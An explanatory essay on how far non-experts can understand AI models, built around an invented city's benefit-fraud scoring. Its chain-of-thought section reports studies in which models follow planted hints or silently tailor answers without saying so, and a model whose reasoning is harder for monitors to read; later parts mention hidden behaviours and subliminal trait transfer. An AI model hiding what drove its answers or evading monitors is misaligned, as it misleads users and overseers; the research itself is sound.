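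Even within one model, an output can have several correct explanations. The first applicant would have avoided review if they had moved house one time fewer, handed in the missing document, or had an income gap of 100 euros instead of 200. An official could give any of these as the reason for the letter. The choice matters because the missing document is the only problem the applicant can fix this week.

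### The text beside the answer

Developers train many recent language models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is the only record of a large model's reasoning that a non-expert can read unaided, and specialists often take it at face value too. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among the papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did so.

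The reasoning a user sees may not be the model's original text. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish between the raw reasoning, the provider's summary of it, and the explanation that appears on the screen. A summary may drop hesitations and changes of course, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, accept that developers have legitimate reasons to withhold the raw text. Competitors could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the answer leaves out. They recommend giving access to qualified outsiders such as embedded evaluators, governments and accredited researchers, which would not include a benefit claimant.

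A faithful explanation reports what produced the output. Davies and Bearman describe three ways a chain of thought can fail to do this. The answer may already be fixed when the text begins, so the text only justifies it. The model may need to generate the text to reach the answer, even though the words don't describe the underlying calculation. Or the wording may carry information in a code that readers don't notice. Each failure needs its own test. To detect after-the-fact justification, researchers plant a hint. To detect words that don't match the calculation, they alter the text. To detect a code, they rephrase the text and check whether performance drops.

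### Planting a hint

The hint test is the most common of these. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question and it answers, say, B. The researcher asks again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the answer changes to C, the hint very probably caused the change. The researcher then checks whether the reasoning mentions the professor or presents C as the result of working through the problem. Among answers that change to the hinted option, the faithfulness rate is the share whose reasoning acknowledges the hint.

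Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) is the best-known study of this kind. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the study planted six types of hint in questions from MMLU and GPQA, two standard tests of academic knowledge. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so users can't take thoroughness as a sign of faithfulness. In another experiment, training led models to exploit hints more and more often, but their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

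Those models are now old, but Young used the same six types of hint on 12 newer or comparable models with downloadable parameters, asking each 498 questions. The answer changed to the hinted option in 10,276 cases, and the hint was acknowledged in the reasoning in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference. The type of hint mattered more. An answer supposedly stolen from a database was acknowledged 79.4% of the time, compared with 53.9% for a professor's opinion and 35.5% for a claim that the model had picked the same option in an earlier conversation.

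The move from 25% to 69.7% can't be read as progress. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, which had scored 39% in Anthropic's study, and suggests that more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledgement and updates to the model could explain the gap. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) also shows that results depend heavily on who or what does the marking. One automatic marker ranked Qwen3.5-27B first among the 12 models, while another ranked it seventh based on the same texts.

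For an ordinary user, another of Young's results may matter more. Using a cruder count of telltale words, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as suppression, but the answers may omit the hint only because they are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a person who receives only the answer usually doesn't learn about the hint.

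*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, August 2026) reports a test that is somewhat closer to office work than quiz questions with planted tips. One question concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and it came with material suggesting that the user was liberal or conservative. The material was either in the user's message or in something that a software tool had supposedly fetched, and it either stated the preference in a summary or left the model to infer it from raw items such as emails and browsing history. The researchers counted only cases in which the same model took no firm side without the material. They also required the reasoning to state a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter standard than a bare mention.

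All 15 models they tested met this standard less often when the material came through a tool, and also when the preference was implicit. The difference between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. Instructing the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source narrowed the gap in silent tailoring on seven models and widened it on four. On some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because reporting about user messages got worse. An assistant that drafted recommendations from the city's case files would get most of its material through tools and in raw form, the conditions in which the models' stated reasons met the standard least often.

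Some failures occur without planted material. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models sometimes give the same answer to logically contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. For example, a model might answer yes to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?"

### Incomplete but informative

Several researchers think that these tests set the wrong standard. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a text can be incomplete without being unfaithful, because any short account of a vast parallel calculation has to leave most of it out. They took three small models, whose reasoning failed the hint test at least 80% of the time, and sampled repeatedly to see whether the hint would eventually be mentioned. With the professor hint, the chance of at least one mention in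 16 attempts rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. Extra attempts hardly helped when the hints were hidden in metadata or in visual markers. Incompleteness therefore explains part of the problem, but this is little help to a claimant, who receives only one text.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, makes a stronger case in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It suggests treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad. A model can use a simple hint without writing anything down, so there is little reason to expect the hint to appear. If the hint takes several steps to work out, the steps should show up. METR replaced the simple hints with harder ones, such as an email giving the target answer as the solution to a brainteaser plus four. Among 21,272 runs in which models could not have used the hint without writing, METR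 found only three in which the text plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the hint. An automatic detector that read the reasoning caught 99.3% of the runs that used a hint and wrongly flagged about 4% of those that didn't. It caught 99% when models could use the hint without writing anything.

These numbers are impressive for a developer who wants to catch a model misbehaving, but they mean less for someone who wants a true explanation, because METR used a relaxed standard. In one of its examples, the model attributes the clue to a dream and then does the arithmetic in full. The text passes because it includes all the steps, although a reader who believed it would be wrong about where the answer came from. METR also used a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to rely on the clues. The results of Gema and colleagues fit the scratchpad idea only partly. A model can easily act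 on a political preference without writing anything, so silence about it is unsurprising. But under the scratchpad idea, implicit preferences should leave more trace than explicit ones, and they left less.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) reason that if an explanation reveals how a model decides, it should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. They showed other language models a model's answer to one question and asked them to predict its answer to a slightly different question, with and without its explanation of the first answer. The score is the gain in accuracy divided by the largest possible gain. For example, if explanations raised accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain would be 9 points out of a possible 30, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions on topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas,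 the scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those that other models, even stronger ones, wrote for the same answers.

So the explanations do contain information about how a model decides, though well under half of what a perfect explanation would add. Between 5% and 15% of them misled all five predicting models into the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it swerved. In most of their other data, misleading explanations had less to do with sex or race than with the features most relevant to the task, such as education when predicting income. This suggests difficulty in putting the decision into words more than an attempt to hide prejudice.

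METR found that the steps appear in the text when a model needs the scratchpad, but such cases may be getting rarer. Davies and Bearman note that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier models, and that the model could complete many more tasks without one. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra says that the findings about evading monitors come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade them, and that OpenAI has seen no sign of reasoning hidden in code. Davies and Bearman found that none of the three leading developers reports a full set of faithfulness tests, so outsiders can't easily tell how far the trend has gone.

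A text can also be faithful and still give a bad reason. A language model trained on the pneumonia records might write that a patient is low-risk because of asthma, and this could be a true account of its computation. Spotting such errors takes knowledge of the subject. Li and colleagues gave a panel of three language models some code, another model's reasoning and answer about its security flaws, and the correct answer. The panel recognised only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. One analysis that all three models accepted claimed that hidden null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text, would make a program reserve too little memory. A human expert rejected it because the function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character.

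## Rules written in numbers and who can read them

Suppose the invented city tries out a smaller model with two yes-or-no features. x1 is 1 if a required document is missing, and x2 is 1 if the applicant has moved house in the past year. Training produces the sum z = −2 + 1.5x1 + x2, and the model turns z into a score with the same formula as before, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). There are only four possible combinations of features, so a table with four rows can list every score the model can give.

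| Missing document | Recent move | Sum z | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | −2 | 0.12 |
| Yes | No | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| No | Yes | −1 | 0.27 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.5 | 0.62 |

The weight of 1.5 for a missing document adds 0.26 to the score of an applicant who has stayed put and 0.35 to the score of one who has moved. The effect varies because the formula flattens out towards 0 and 1, so the same step in z changes the score most around the middle. The effect on the odds, meaning the probability of an overpaid claim divided by the probability of a correct one, is the same for everybody. A missing document multiplies them by e^1.5, or about 4.5. Odds therefore describe the weight's effect exactly, but hardly any applicants use them.

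An applicant who saw only the two weights couldn't put the city's rule into words, because the rule also depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the city reviews people who have both a missing document and a recent move. With 0.35, it reviews everyone with a missing document, whether or not they moved recently. With 0.25, it reviews everyone with either one.

### A rule that is in none of the weights

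Now suppose the city wants to catch forms that conflict with the population register. This time x1 is 1 if the applicant declares a partner, and x2 is 1 if the register lists a partner at the address. An application should go to review if exactly one of them is 1.

No weighted sum can do this, whatever the weights. Both mismatched cases would need sums above the threshold, and both matching cases would need sums at or below it. But the two mismatched cases always add up to the same total as the two matching cases, because each pair contains every weight once and the constant twice. A small neural network manages it with two nodes, which researchers also call neurons:

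h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

output = h1 − 2h2

The expression max(0, …) replaces any negative number with zero. If neither source shows a partner, both neurons and the output are 0. If one source does, h1 is 1, h2 is 0 and the output is 1. If both do, h1 is 2, h2 is 1 and the output is 2 − 2 = 0.

A reader has to run the four cases to find the rule "exactly one of the two", because it isn't apparent from the list of weights. Both features have a weight of 1 wherever they appear, which suggests that each pushes towards a review, and the −2 could be a penalty for almost anything.

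Different numbers can produce the same function. An engineer could multiply everything inside h2 by 10, which gives max(0, 10x1 + 10x2 − 10), and change the −2 in the output to −0.2. The network would still compute the same function, so a weight of 10 needn't matter more than a weight of 1. A network with the output max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2 − x1) also gives the right answer in all four cases, but each feature has a positive weight in one neuron and a negative weight in the other. Two engineers could therefore describe the workings of their networks differently and both be correct.

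### Looking up similar cases

Hossain and Ahmed consider the nearest-neighbour method easy to explain, which is reasonable for a single decision with few features. Anyone can understand that the most similar past claim turned out to be overpaid, but it is harder to say what "similar" means.

Suppose the city gives each applicant the label of the closest past case, measuring distance in the usual way (square the difference on each feature, add up the squares and take the root). The applicant has two house moves, one missing document and an income gap of 200 euros. Past case A had two moves, one missing document and a gap of 400 euros, and the claim was overpaid. Past case B had one move, two missing documents and a gap of 200 euros, and the claim was correct. If the city records income gaps in hundreds of euros, A is at a distance of 2 and B at about 1.4, so the applicant is not reviewed.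 If it records them in thousands, A is at 0.2 and B is still at about 1.4, so the applicant gets a letter.

Developers usually rescale the features to avoid such accidents, but any rescaling involves a judgement about how many euros are equivalent to one house move. The applicant hears about the similar claim but not about that judgement.

With more features, even the closest past case may not resemble the applicant much. If there were 200 yes-or-no features that behaved like independent coin tosses, a typical past case would differ from the applicant on 100 of them, and the closest of 8,000 cases would still differ on about 73. Real features tend to be correlated, so the closest case would probably differ on fewer, but the applicant could still reasonably object that it was nothing like theirs.

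The number of records is a separate problem. A logistic regression condenses the 8,000 cases into four parameters, but a nearest-neighbour model keeps every case, each with three features and a label. That makes 32,000 numbers, and there is no shorter way to state the rule. To find out how the model treats people who move often, a tenants' representative would have to try many invented applicants and look for a pattern. Showing applicants their nearest neighbours would also reveal parts of other people's benefit files.

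Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tested how well people can judge a prediction from similar cases. They showed 98 English speakers a neural network's readings of 36 handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. The network had misread half of the digits. Participants saw three past examples beside each digit. One group saw the nearest examples, and the other saw examples more typical of the digit the network had chosen. Participants rated how correct each reading seemed on a five-point scale. Those shown the nearest examples gave correct readings an average of 4.35 and incorrect ones 2.83, while those shown typical examples gave 4.33 and 2.49.

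People managed reasonably well with near neighbours but spotted errors better with typical examples. The typical examples were on average farther from the digit being classified, so they showed less literally what the method counted as close. The study's task was also easier than it would be in a benefits office, because people can compare two shapes at a glance but not two rows of 200 entries.

### From short rules to large networks

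A short list of rules is among the most readable kinds of model. A reader goes down the list and stops at the first rule that applies. The city's list might start with the official's rule about missing documents and income gaps, then send anyone who has moved three or more times to review, and let everyone else through.

A decision tree is a set of questions in which each answer determines the next question. A tree with ten levels of yes-or-no questions has up to 1,024 end points. Any one applicant's result depends on at most ten questions, so an official can explain a single decision. But few people could keep the whole tree in their heads or notice that similar families get different results on distant branches.

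A random forest also removes the single path of questions. It trains, say, 500 trees on different random samples of the cases and averages their results. Explaining one applicant's score in full would take up to 5,000 questions and answers. Many of the trees would disagree, and the reason for the score would be the balance among them. An ordinary neural network has no questions to follow, since each case passes through all the layers of weights.

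A long model can put readers off even when nothing in it is hidden. *Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)* (2021) reports a survey in which people rated how easy they found several models to understand. One was a linear model, a plain weighted sum, with 14 features. Another showed the contributions of six features plus one unexplained amount from a hidden model. People found this second model easier than the linear one when the unexplained amount made up 10% of the prediction. When it made up 40%, the ratings fell, mainly because people felt that too much of the prediction came from an unknown combination of features. The ratings record how easy a model felt to understand, which people may misjudge.

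### Guessing the price of a flat

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) measured what people could do with a readable formula. They ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 lay people, recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of flats on New York's Upper West Side. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat. Four groups had a model's help and saw the same predictions. They differed only in whether the model used two features (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and whether participants could see its weights. A fifth group had no model. After ten practice flats, the participants with a model went through twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then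 estimated the price themselves.

People who could see the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions most accurately, as the researchers had expected. People who could see the eight-feature formula were the least accurate, behind even those who saw no weights, though the researchers made this comparison only after looking at the data.

Being able to guess the model's predictions didn't help people use them. On ordinary flats, participants who could see the two-feature formula followed its predictions no more closely than participants with the hidden eight-feature model followed theirs. Participants would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model.

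The last flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, so the two extra ones raised the predicted price by $700,000. Participants who could see the formula corrected this inflated prediction less than those who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American median, gave the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the remaining experiments to look for the reason. In the third, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights disappeared. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants were warned when a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who got no warning, the people who saw the weights did worse again, but the warning removed the difference. The researchers suspect that the numbers distracted people from the flat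 itself. In the first two experiments, seeing the weights may also have fixed an inflated price in people's minds, because it let them work out the model's prediction in advance.

All of this concerns one type of model and one subject. The eight-feature formula also had a negative weight for the total number of rooms, which may have confused people. An estate agent would probably have noticed the bathrooms without being warned.

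The researchers designed that flat after reading the weights and seeing that the model would overvalue bathrooms. They note that this would have been harder with a hidden model. Specialists therefore used the formula to find a weakness that many lay readers of the same formula overlooked. The specialists were looking for flaws and could take their time, whereas the participants were trying to price a dozen flats for $2.50. A design panel could be in either position, depending on what the city asks it to do.

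### Definitions of fairness

A panel will also encounter mathematics when engineers propose a formal definition of fairness. Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, tested understanding of three such definitions in a hiring scenario.

Suppose 20 men and 10 women apply for six jobs, and 4 of the men and 8 of the women are qualified. Demographic parity requires job offers in proportion to applications, so 4 men and 2 women must get offers. A company can satisfy this definition by making offers to all 4 qualified men and only 2 of the 8 qualified women, turning down the other 6.

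Equal opportunity compares one kind of error between the groups. The version based on false negatives requires the company to turn down the same share of qualified men as of qualified women. The company fails because it turns down 0% of the qualified men and 75% of the qualified women. The version based on false positives compares the shares of unqualified men and women who get offers, and the company passes because no unqualified person gets one. Equalized odds requires both kinds of error to match, so the company fails because of its false negatives.

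Saha and colleagues first tested 147 people on demographic parity, which they considered the simplest definition of fairness. Participants read it as a rule a company had to follow and answered nine questions, such as whether the rule always lets the manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants. They got 6.2 right on average. That score is less impressive given that seven of the questions had only two possible answers, so guessing would have got about three or four of those right.

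The second study gave each of 349 people one of four rules, counting the two versions of equal opportunity separately, and added pictures to the explanations. Participants earned an average of 53% of the available points after Saha and colleagues removed questions that didn't fit well with the rest. People with a bachelor's degree or more scored 14 percentage points higher than people who hadn't finished high school. People given the false-negative rule scored 11 points lower than those given demographic parity. Several participants wondered why qualified people were going without jobs, which seems to have distracted them from the rule. In a benefits office, a different rule might be the difficult one, since a false positive there puts an honest applicant under review, and a claimants' group would understand that error very well.

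Participants were poor judges of their own understanding. In the second study, the typical participant agreed that they knew how to apply the rule, but this confidence was unrelated to their score. The first study had found a moderate link. An engineer therefore learns little by asking a panel whether everything is clear. People who understood less also tended to object less. In the first study, participants who disagreed with the rule scored an average of 7.02 out of 9, while those who agreed with it averaged 5.50. The second study found the same tendency, but it was weak, with a correlation of 0.11.

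### Tables of errors

Non-experts may do better with the results of a model than with its weights, since results are counts of people. Specialists usually present them in a confusion matrix, a table that sorts the cases by what the model predicted and what was true. For the city's original model, with a threshold of 0.35, it looks like this:

| | Claim was overpaid | Claim was correct |
|---|---|---|
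| Sent to review | 120 | 180 |
| Not sent to review | 80 | 1,620 |

A confusion matrix sorts a model's predictions into true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. In *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020) showed tables with those labels to 7 interviewees and 102 survey participants, using data from COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk of reoffending. All the interviewees and 98% of the survey participants had trouble with the terms. One respondent thought that whoever had chosen to present the data this way should lose their job. Just over half of the survey participants were also unsure in which direction to read the table.

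The researchers then gave each of 483 other people one of five versions and asked them 11 questions. With the standard table, people answered 6.65 correctly on average. Replacing the technical terms with phrases such as "labeled high risk" and "re-offended" raised the average by 1.54. A flow chart with the same plain labels added another 0.73. A tree diagram was no better than the plain table, and a bar chart helped only with questions about what would happen to a new defendant.

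Plain labels also raised the table's rating for ease from 2.9 to 5.1 out of 7. The flow chart didn't feel easier than the plain table, even though people who used it got more answers right. A council that asked residents which of the two they preferred might well pick the less useful one.

Plain labels helped mostly on questions that asked people to find a number in the table or say what would happen to a new defendant. On questions that asked them to compare groups or work out a percentage, the improvement was small enough to be chance. Comparisons and percentages can mislead. In the city's table, 180 of the 1,800 people with correct claims went to review, which is 10%. The same 180 people make up 60% of the 300 under review. A council defending the model could quote the 10%, a tenants' group could quote the 60%, and both would be right. *Keeping Designers in the Loop* (2019) extends this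 kind of display with an interface where people without a technical background compare models that trade one type of error for another.

### What specialists can now read inside a large network

In the network that compares the form with the register, each neuron has a job that a person can name. The neuron h1 counts how many of the two sources show a partner, and h2 responds only if both do. For years, most researchers believed that few neurons in large networks had such clear jobs. Anthropic (2023) held that single neurons were not a natural unit for people to study, because many respond to seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in an image network, responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was that a network with too few neurons for all its concepts uses the same neurons for unrelated ones.

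In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the evidence. A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, treated each neuron's positive and negative responses separately. Roughly 90% of these responses had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

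Many of the apparent mixtures are extensions of a single idea. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later also responded to "do it yourself", which contains neither string. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how weak a response to include.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a compatible result at Anthropic with a different method, looking at what each neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 promotes the same name, "John", for two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Changing a fact that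 a model had learned usually meant changing many neurons, though most of these had to do with concepts related to the fact.

Specialists can also use AI to describe neurons instead of writing every description by hand. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents investigate neurons and describe them in ordinary language. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Predicting how strongly a neuron responds to each word was harder. When the researchers replaced strong responses with predictions based on the descriptions, they recovered 73% of the performance that the original model lost without the neuron. They acknowledge that some neurons mix unrelated meanings.

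Understanding each neuron in a model isn't enough to understand the model. Even in the two-neuron network, someone who knew what each neuron did would still have to combine them to find the rule. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or piece of a word) to predict almost as well as they do with all their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At ten seconds per description, a person would take nearly 800 hours to read about the neurons the largest model needs for one token.

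Other specialists doubt that networks will be so easy to read. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) tested the popular idea that each concept corresponds to a direction in a network's internal numbers, so that adding more of that direction gives more of the concept. He found a single direction that steered a model towards four different tasks depending on how strongly he applied it. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, which long aimed to understand networks' mechanisms completely, now gives priority to work that could help safety within 18 months.

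Non-experts can understand some of this, such as the statement that a neuron responds to stories about the Titanic, and Goodfire, the company behind the work of Cammarata and of Tigges and colleagues, has put an atlas of neurons online. But a claimant who wants to know whether moving house counted against them can't find out from a list of neuron descriptions. Someone has to run the model, find the neurons that matter for benefit cases, switch them off and see whether the recommendation changes. This takes skill and access to the parameters, which the makers of most leading models do not release. In the forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the labs knows whether the methods work on the labs' private designs, but expects at least some of the methods to carry over.

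An auditor acting for claimants could learn more from it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons helped an auditor uncover hidden behaviours in models that had undergone extra training. Neurons were also generally better than keyword searches at detecting harmful text, though usually worse than classifiers trained for the purpose. Lo's rough equality between builders and outsiders is therefore already weakening in favour of people with the right tools.

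### Should the city use a model that nobody can read?

Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should build models that people can read from the start. Rudin writes that the usual approach, building an unreadable model and explaining it afterwards, perpetuates bad practice and could do catastrophic harm. If a separate explanation matched the model in every case, the city could use the explanation as its model and discard the original. Otherwise, the explanation will mislead some applicants about their own cases, and those applicants won't know it.

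*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, repeats her proposal for a strict rule that nobody should use an unreadable model for decisions that deeply affect people's lives without proving that no readable model is similarly accurate. She and her co-writers expect that such a rule would rarely, if ever, allow an unreadable model.

For tables of ordinary features like the city's, readable models are often about as accurate as unreadable ones. The methods that Caruana and colleagues compared on the pneumonia records included readable ones, and all of them performed almost equally well. The Rashomon effect also supports Rudin's argument, because one of the many equally accurate models may well be short. But no readable model comes close to a large language model at reading letters or holding a conversation. The city could still decide that reviewing benefit claims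 doesn't require a large language model.

The experiments provide a more troublesome reply, because lay people who could see the flat-price model's weights were worse at catching its mistakes and found the eight-feature version harder to predict than a hidden model. Both versions would pass most specialists' tests of readability. Rudin's survey mentions these experiments and calls some of the results nonintuitive. The experiments show that a rule requiring readable models would need to specify who must be able to read them, and that somebody should test whether those people can.

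The city may still have reason to use a readable model despite these results, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues give several. Policymakers can check that a court's model doesn't use race or a stand-in for it, specialists can anticipate the inputs that will cause trouble, and field workers can apply a simple rule in their heads. People may also be more willing to adopt a model they find simple, although their experiments didn't test this.

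For the benefit model, Rudin's position seems right. The data are a short table, the decisions matter a lot to poor households, and the points system already fits on one sheet. Many applicants would still misread it or miss its unusual cases, but a tenants' representative could take it to a welfare adviser, who might see within an afternoon how the points for house moves affect people fleeing violence. If the city had bought a large language model instead, the adviser would first have to ask the company for access.

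## What a training set shows and what it does not

The points for house moves came from 8,000 old case files, so a welfare adviser who wanted to know the reason for them might ask the city for the files. If the city removed the names and handed the files over, the adviser could read the whole training set in about seven weeks, at two minutes a file. The adviser would then have seen the data used to train the model, but might still find it hard to tell what the model had learned from it or why the files look the way they do.

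### Two districts with the same error rate

Suppose a city has two districts, Northside and Southside, each with 1,000 residents who all claim income support. In both districts, 10% of the claims are too high. Inspectors check 500 randomly chosen claims in Northside and 100 in Southside. The city labels a claim 1 if an inspector found an overpayment and 0 otherwise, so every unchecked claim gets a 0.

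| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that are too high | 100 | 100 |
| Claims checked | 500 | 100 |
| Claims labelled 1 | 50 | 10 |
| Error rate in the data | 5% | 1% |
| Overpaid claims labelled 0 | 50 | 90 |

A logistic regression with district as its only input would have a constant of −4.6 and a weight of 1.65 for living in Northside, which gives Northside residents a score of 0.05 and Southside residents 0.01. The training worked as it should, but the difference between the scores reflects where the inspectors went.

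An adviser couldn't see this in any single record, because a Southside claim with the label 0 looks the same whether an inspector cleared it or nobody opened it. Counting all the labels would show the fivefold difference, but the labels would be the same if Northside had five times as many overpaid claims. Testing the model on held-back cases wouldn't help either, because their labels come from the same inspections and would match the scores almost perfectly.

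Adding a column that records whether each claim was checked would solve the problem. The adviser could then divide 50 by 500 and 10 by 100 and get 10% both times. This works only because the inspectors chose claims at random. If they had followed tip-offs in Southside and found 40 overpaid claims among the 100 they checked, the same calculation would have given a rate of 40% there.

The error can also sustain itself. If the city has 600 checks next year and divides them in proportion to the scores, it will make 500 in Northside and 100 in Southside. The inspectors will again find 50 and 10 overpaid claims, and the new data will match the old. Deleting the district from the model may not stop this. If Northside is full of renters who move often, a weight on house moves can have much the same effect. The adviser may therefore have found where the points for house moves came from.

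### More text than anyone can read

A person could at least read all of 8,000 files. The training set of GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI released in 2019, was 40 gigabytes of text from over 8 million documents, according to *What Survives a Loop?* (2026). That is roughly 10 billion tokens by the paper's rule of thumb. Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 2024, used 18 trillion, according to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026). At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person reading day and night would need about 55 years for GPT-2's training set and more than 100,000 years for Qwen2.5's. Companies often don't publish the size of the training sets for their strongest models, so it is hard to say how much larger they have become since.

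Reading a random sample of a training set shows what is common in the data but will often miss what is rare. Suppose a training set has 18 billion documents and one in 10,000 contains wrong advice about benefits. That makes 1.8 million bad documents, but a random sample of 1,000 would miss all of them about nine times out of ten. Searching for keywords works better, but only if the reader already suspects a particular problem.

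The people who assemble these sets have the same difficulty. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) notes that outsiders who audit large training sets after publication keep finding things that the builders did not report. The paper describes an audit of its own text before training, but that text had only 3.1 billion words, all in Polish from before 1918.

### What companies keep to themselves

Most outsiders never get to sample a model's training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of AI developers, reports that companies are most opaque about their training data, their computing power and how people use their models after release. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of this fall may come from stricter criteria. According to the project's web page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the new edition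 made several indicators harder to satisfy and also scored companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

Publishing a model's parameters doesn't disclose its training data. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) wanted to know which texts had caused certain bad behaviors in four downloadable models. They had all the parameters, but the companies had not disclosed the training data, so they had to search a different collection of web pages and hope it was similar.

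The invented city would have a better excuse than most companies for withholding its training data, because benefit files contain people's incomes and addresses. A claimant may want to see the data behind the model but not want their neighbours to see it.

### What a label leaves out

The adviser in the invented city could have all 2,000 records on a laptop and still lack the inspectors' schedule, so neither size nor secrecy was the problem in Northside. *Shaping Our Tools* (2020), a book chapter about algorithms in the professions, observes that computer scientists usually take transparency to mean openness about a model's internals or its outputs. Statisticians and social scientists also expect to hear how someone gathered and cleaned the data and which thresholds they chose. The broader meaning is the useful one here because it covers facts like the inspectors' schedule.

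The chapter also divides the outcomes a model may learn to predict into those that anyone can check against a record and those that require judgement. The hospital's admission log shows whether a patient came back within thirty days, whereas a pneumonia label records what some doctor concluded. The city's label depends on a caseworker's judgement and, before that, on somebody's decision to check the claim, although it looks like a log entry. Of the 1,940 claims labelled zero in the two districts, inspectors found nothing wrong with 540 and nobody checked the other 1,400, of which 140 were overpaid.

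The zeros that stood for normal heart rates in the pneumonia records were similarly easy to misread. A nurse on that ward could probably have explained them quickly, and the manager who sent the inspectors out could explain the gap between the districts. This is one reason to involve the people who make and label data, since they tend to know what a blank or a zero meant when it was entered.

### A love of cats in lists of numbers

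Even a complete and well-documented training set can have effects that nobody would predict from reading it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that language models picked up a preference for a particular animal from lists of numbers, an effect they called subliminal learning.

In the experiment, the researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats and think about them all the time. They ask it to continue sequences such as 37, 24, 71, 51, and discard any reply that contains anything except numbers. They then train a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about cats. Finally, the researchers ask it about its favourite animal.

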